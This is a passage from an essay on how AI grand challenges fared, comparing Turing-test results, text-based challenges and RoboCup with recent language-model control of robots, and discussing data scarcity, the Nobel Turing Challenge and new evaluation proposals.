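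That supports Hayes and Ford's complaint that the game rewards a con artist. A model whose answers displayed the full range of its knowledge would be recognizable as a machine, so the persona helped partly by making the model seem less capable.

The results give less support to the idea that a machine without a body would reveal itself when asked about physical experience. In the American study, questions about the weather or human experiences were among the least useful, probably because people have written so much about both. Finnish judges who looked for signs of a body and senses were right no more often than they were wrong, though they tried this in only 14 exchanges. An earlier test among rock climbers did support the idea. Segersven and Henttonen report that the model knew climbing slang and facts but couldn't talk convincingly about fear or the discipline of training.

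### Where the ability came from

Contests in which programs tried to pass as human contributed little to this success. Stuart Shieber had predicted as much in 1993, when he argued in *Lessons from a Restricted Turing Test* that the Loebner competition had no clear purpose and that its design prevented any useful outcome. The winners' tricks, such as typing at human speed, did not help anyone build a program that could understand a sentence.

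Jones and Bergen's table provides more direct evidence, because it shows that GPT-4.5 with basic instructions did not do significantly better than ELIZA among either group of judges. If its developers had trained it to pass as human, it would presumably have done better without being told what sort of person to imitate. It's more likely that general training on text made it good at many kinds of conversation, and that it then needed only a short description of a character to pass as human.

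In 2017 researchers at Google introduced the transformer, the kind of neural network behind today's language models, and tested it mainly on machine translation. A text benchmark with the quick, automatic scoring that Cohen had praised therefore helped AI, unlike the best-known conversation contest.

Developers built programs that can discuss almost any subject without first building a robot that could find a ball, which undercuts the claim that AI needed a physical goal. This success doesn't refute the more modest claim that soccer is useful for some kinds of research. Supporters of embodiment can also reply that the programs were trained on text by people who had learned through their bodies what is heavy, hot or out of reach. On this view, language models depend indirectly on physical experience, though their developers didn't need robots to provide it.

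### Cohen's four challenges after 20 years

Cohen recommended robot soccer alongside three challenges that a machine could attempt with text alone. The four make a rough natural experiment because he proposed them together and for similar reasons.

| Challenge | Goal | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Handy Andy | Write a five-page report on any subject | Language models do this in minutes, with some errors |
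| Never-ending language learning | Learn to read, and learn more by reading | Models learn language from text, but not in one continuous process |
| Schoolwork | Match the skills of an eight- or nine-year-old | Models can do the written work |
| Robot soccer | Beat the World Cup champions | Small humanoids have played eleven a side at a slow jog |

Handy Andy is now too easy to be an interesting test. The benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis (2026) tests models on projects that involve several weeks of work and thousands of source files. Accuracy is still a problem. On the firm's test of factual knowledge, GPT-6 Astra gave a wrong answer, instead of declining to answer, to about half of the questions it didn't get right. The figure for an earlier OpenAI model was 92 per cent. On a test of reasoning about professional documents, GPT-6 Astra met every requirement in 31 per cent of attempts.

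Language models are strong evidence for the hypothesis behind Burke's language-learning challenge, that text alone can teach a program to understand text, at least if understanding means being able to answer questions and explain a passage. Carnegie Mellon University's NELL program, which began reading the web around the clock in 2010 and collected millions of facts, was closer to what Burke imagined. Language models learned more by processing vast amounts of text in large training runs, without building an explicit list of facts.

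The schoolwork challenge included learning by being told. A model can follow a new rule for the rest of a conversation but usually needs written notes to apply it in the next one, while a child may still remember the rule days later.

These outcomes weaken Cohen's case for soccer's careful organisation. Machines met the Handy Andy challenge first, even though nobody had built a movement like RoboCup around it. Soccer's organisation hasn't been enough to achieve the RoboCup goal.

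Cohen's advice to put breadth before excellence looks better. The language model GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, could write about nearly any subject but often wrote nonsense. Its successors improved in many subjects at once. Soccer was his main example of this "developmental" strategy, but language models illustrate it better because they cover much more.

The comparison between text and soccer isn't fair, because the soccer goal is much harder. With text, a machine only had to match a child at school, but at soccer it has to beat the best adults in the world. A fair test would put the robots against a team of eight-year-olds. Robots that move at 2 m/s and can't follow a ball through the air would probably lose that match too, so soccer would still lag behind text. Companies have also spent far more on language models than universities have on soccer robots.

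### Text models with robot bodies

Robots are now benefiting from AI's progress in text. Google DeepMind (2025) described a system with two models. The first interprets a request, looks up information if necessary and plans the steps. It sends each step in ordinary language to the second, which turns it into movement.

Gemini Robotics 2, which followed in July 2026, can control a humanoid from its feet to its fingertips, according to The Next Web's *Google’s new AI can now walk a humanoid across the room*. Its success rate varied widely by task. Humanoid Guide's *Google DeepMind demonstrates Gemini Robotics 2 humanoid control* gives 76.3 per cent for picking things up from a shelf and 45.7 per cent for picking them up from the floor. The robot succeeded in 92 per cent of attempts to unscrew a light bulb but only 36 per cent of attempts to screw one in. Both tasks require knowing what a bulb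 is, but screwing one in also requires the robot to line up the thread, which takes touch and precision.

#### Models that weren't built for robots

General-purpose models have begun to control robots too. *OpenAI's Astra model is shockingly good at robotics* (Williams, 2026) describes how an OpenAI employee connected GPT-6 Astra to a cheap robot arm and some paintbrushes. On its fifth attempt, the model painted a good likeness of the Golden Gate Bridge. OpenAI had advertised the model's skill at computer tasks, including 3D design, and its understanding of space seems to have carried over to controlling the arm.

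*Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026), by Artificial Analysis, is a more systematic test. Each model controlled a simulated Unitree G1, a commercial humanoid, in ten household and industrial tasks. It could practise each task five times, keeping only the notes and code it wrote, and then had to do the task in ten new scenes with different rooms and lighting. The best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of the 100 episodes.

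The result shows that a model can work out how to use an unfamiliar body and write down what it has learned. It is weaker evidence about physical skill, because a simulator has no worn joints or loose cables and much also depends on which program moves the legs. In July 2026 the AI company Anthropic reported that language models mostly failed when they had to control a robot's joints directly. They could complete real tasks when they made the decisions and supervised an already trained controller that handled movement and balance.

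In RoboColiseum, an October 2026 simulation contest, four general models beat specialised robot programs at following instructions and judging space, according to 华尔街见闻's *全球顶级角斗场RoboColiseum爆冷！Opus 5.5竟击败GPT6、Gemini 4*. But all four did worse than the best specialised program at handling objects, in tasks such as opening doors and pouring. In one task, a model recognised a cooking pot but gripped it badly. It used the handles only after the researchers told it to, and then lifted the pot with both hands.

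Speed is another weakness. In one RoboColiseum experiment, a task took about 32 minutes on average, longer than any of B-Human's official matches in 2026. *Robot-Use Agents*, an essay by a researcher at MIT, attributes such delays to the models' slow reasoning and to internet connections. B-Human's software, by contrast, has to update its decisions 60 times a second.

Progress has become very fast, however. Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) reports that language models now rank first and second on robot-control tests, ahead of every system designed only for robots. On five benchmarks, the share of tasks that the best system completes at least 80 per cent of the time rose from 25 to 43 per cent in three months, after rising only eight points in the year before.

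Playground also reports that relative capabilities rose more than ninefold in those three months. The figure is based on odds, which can make an improvement sound larger than it is. For a system that beats a rival 90 per cent of the time, a ninefold rise takes the odds from 9 to 1 to 81 to 1, or a win rate of about 99 per cent. Playground sells evaluations of such systems, so it benefits from interest in them, but it acknowledges that robots are slow and that most tasks on real robots remain unsolved.

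### Is the goal to blame for the lag?

*Evaluation of Habitat Robotics using Large Language Models* (2025) contrasts large language models' excellent results in mathematics and programming with their poor results in simulated housework, where they coordinated badly, lost track of the task and failed to recover from mistakes. Supporters of embodied AI can point out that these weaknesses were hard to predict from text benchmarks.

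The roboticist Hans Moravec described this pattern in the 1980s, when he observed that it is easier to make computers do well on adult intelligence tests than to give them the perception and movement skills of a one-year-old. Dennett argued that a machine that passed the Turing test would be good at many other things. He was largely right about written work, but a model that can pass as a person can still fail at physical tasks such as holding a pot.

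Rodney Brooks drew a stronger conclusion. *Can bolting LLMs onto robots improve the robots' performance?* quotes him as saying, "Language is not related to the hard problems of robotics in any way." This is hard to accept given the results from 2026. Models trained largely on text have made robots better at understanding instructions, planning and noticing mistakes, which are all hard problems in robotics. Brooks's claim is more plausible for grip and balance.

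The opposing explanation is that robots lag because data is scarce and hardware is expensive, so a different goal would have made little difference. People had already filled the internet with text, but hardly anybody had recorded the forces and finger movements used in tying a bag. *Demonstration-Free Robotic Control via LLM Agents* (2026) estimates that there is 10,000 to 100,000 times less data for training robots than text on the internet. It lists the limited variety of this data as a likely reason the success rates of some robot programs fall from 95 per cent to below 30 per cent after modest changes in their surroundings.

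Collecting more data on physical tasks takes a lot of labour. *From folding boxes to fixing vacuums, GEN-1 robotics model hits 99% reliability* reports that the company Generalist gathered over half a million hours of data by having people wear pincers that recorded their movements during manual work. Collecting 10,000 times that amount would take 1,000 people 2,500 years, even if each recorded 2,000 hours a year.

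If scarce data is the main cause, more data should help, and some evidence suggests that it does. In Scientific American's interview *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots*, a roboticist whose challenges included inserting a key and spreading peanut butter said he had expected robots to need a sense of force for both. The company Physical Intelligence managed both within months using cameras alone, after people had demonstrated the tasks many times by remote control. Simulation can replace some demonstrations. According to Humanoids Daily's *Skild AI’s S1 Learns Soccer Through More Than 140 Years* (2026), a robot practised soccer against itself for over 140 simulated years before it played on a real pitch.

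Data and hardware explain the lag better than the choice of goals does. RoboCup gave researchers a physical goal for almost 30 years, but that alone didn't give them enough data or good enough robots. The two explanations overlap, though, because a funder that cares about a physical goal may pay someone to collect the data. Supporters of embodiment are also right about measurement, since researchers discovered the trouble with bulbs and pots by having machines handle them.

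### Kitano's other 2050 goal

In 2016 Hiroaki Kitano proposed a new goal for AI: building a system that could make scientific discoveries worthy of a Nobel Prize. He described the project in detail in 2021 as the Nobel Turing Challenge. The system should be highly autonomous and do science as well as the best human scientists by 2050, the same deadline as for robot soccer.

The name of the Nobel Turing Challenge combines two questions. The first is whether a machine can make Nobel-level discoveries at all. The second, which resembles Turing's, is whether other scientists could tell that the work came from a machine, or whether the machine would develop a different way of doing science. Kitano suspected that it might work differently. Human scientists can't read everything in their field and tend to choose questions that already seem important. A machine could generate huge numbers of hypotheses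 and test as many as possible, including ones that look unpromising. This is closer to how Deep Blue searched than to how people usually describe scientific insight.

The new goal is a grand challenge in the sense RoboCup's founders gave the term, because success would be valuable in itself. It also includes physical work, since in many sciences a person or machine has to carry out experiments. It has drawbacks as a benchmark, because a committee chooses the winners, often decades after the discovery, and a near miss gets no score.

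Protein research had a more practical measure of progress. Every two years since 1994, teams in a contest called CASP have tried to predict protein shapes that laboratories have determined but not yet published. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold program did so well in 2020 that two of its developers shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. AlphaFold falls short of Kitano's autonomous scientist because people chose the problem and built the program. But CASP had objective scoring, hidden answers and an immediate scientific use, and it didn't require a machine to imitate a person or have a body.

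### Measures that don't involve imitation

Other researchers want to stop measuring AI against people. The consensus at The Next Turing Tests, a 2025 conference in Cambridge, was that Turing's test was a limiting metaphor, though not an obsolete one. *From Imitation to Insight*, from King's E-Lab, reports that participants favoured a range of tests of how systems learn, reason and affect people.

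In August 2026 a *Science* article, also titled *The next Turing tests*, proposed three standpoints for evaluating AI. Hernandez-Orallo, Collins and colleagues (2026) called them diversity, partnership and systemicity:

- Diversity means asking whether a system has the right strengths and weaknesses for a particular role, instead of placing every system on one ladder that leads to human level and beyond.
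- Partnership means asking whether people who work with the system become more capable, or come to rely on it and lose their own skills.
- Systemicity means asking whether a use of AI benefits society as a whole, including people other than the user.

RoboCup's 2050 goal fits these proposals poorly. It doesn't require robots to pass as people, but it still measures success by whether they beat people. The household and rescue leagues come closer to partnership because their robots are supposed to help someone. But neither partnership nor systemicity would be easy to score. A loss of skill might take years to appear, and researchers would need a comparison group to show that the AI had caused it.
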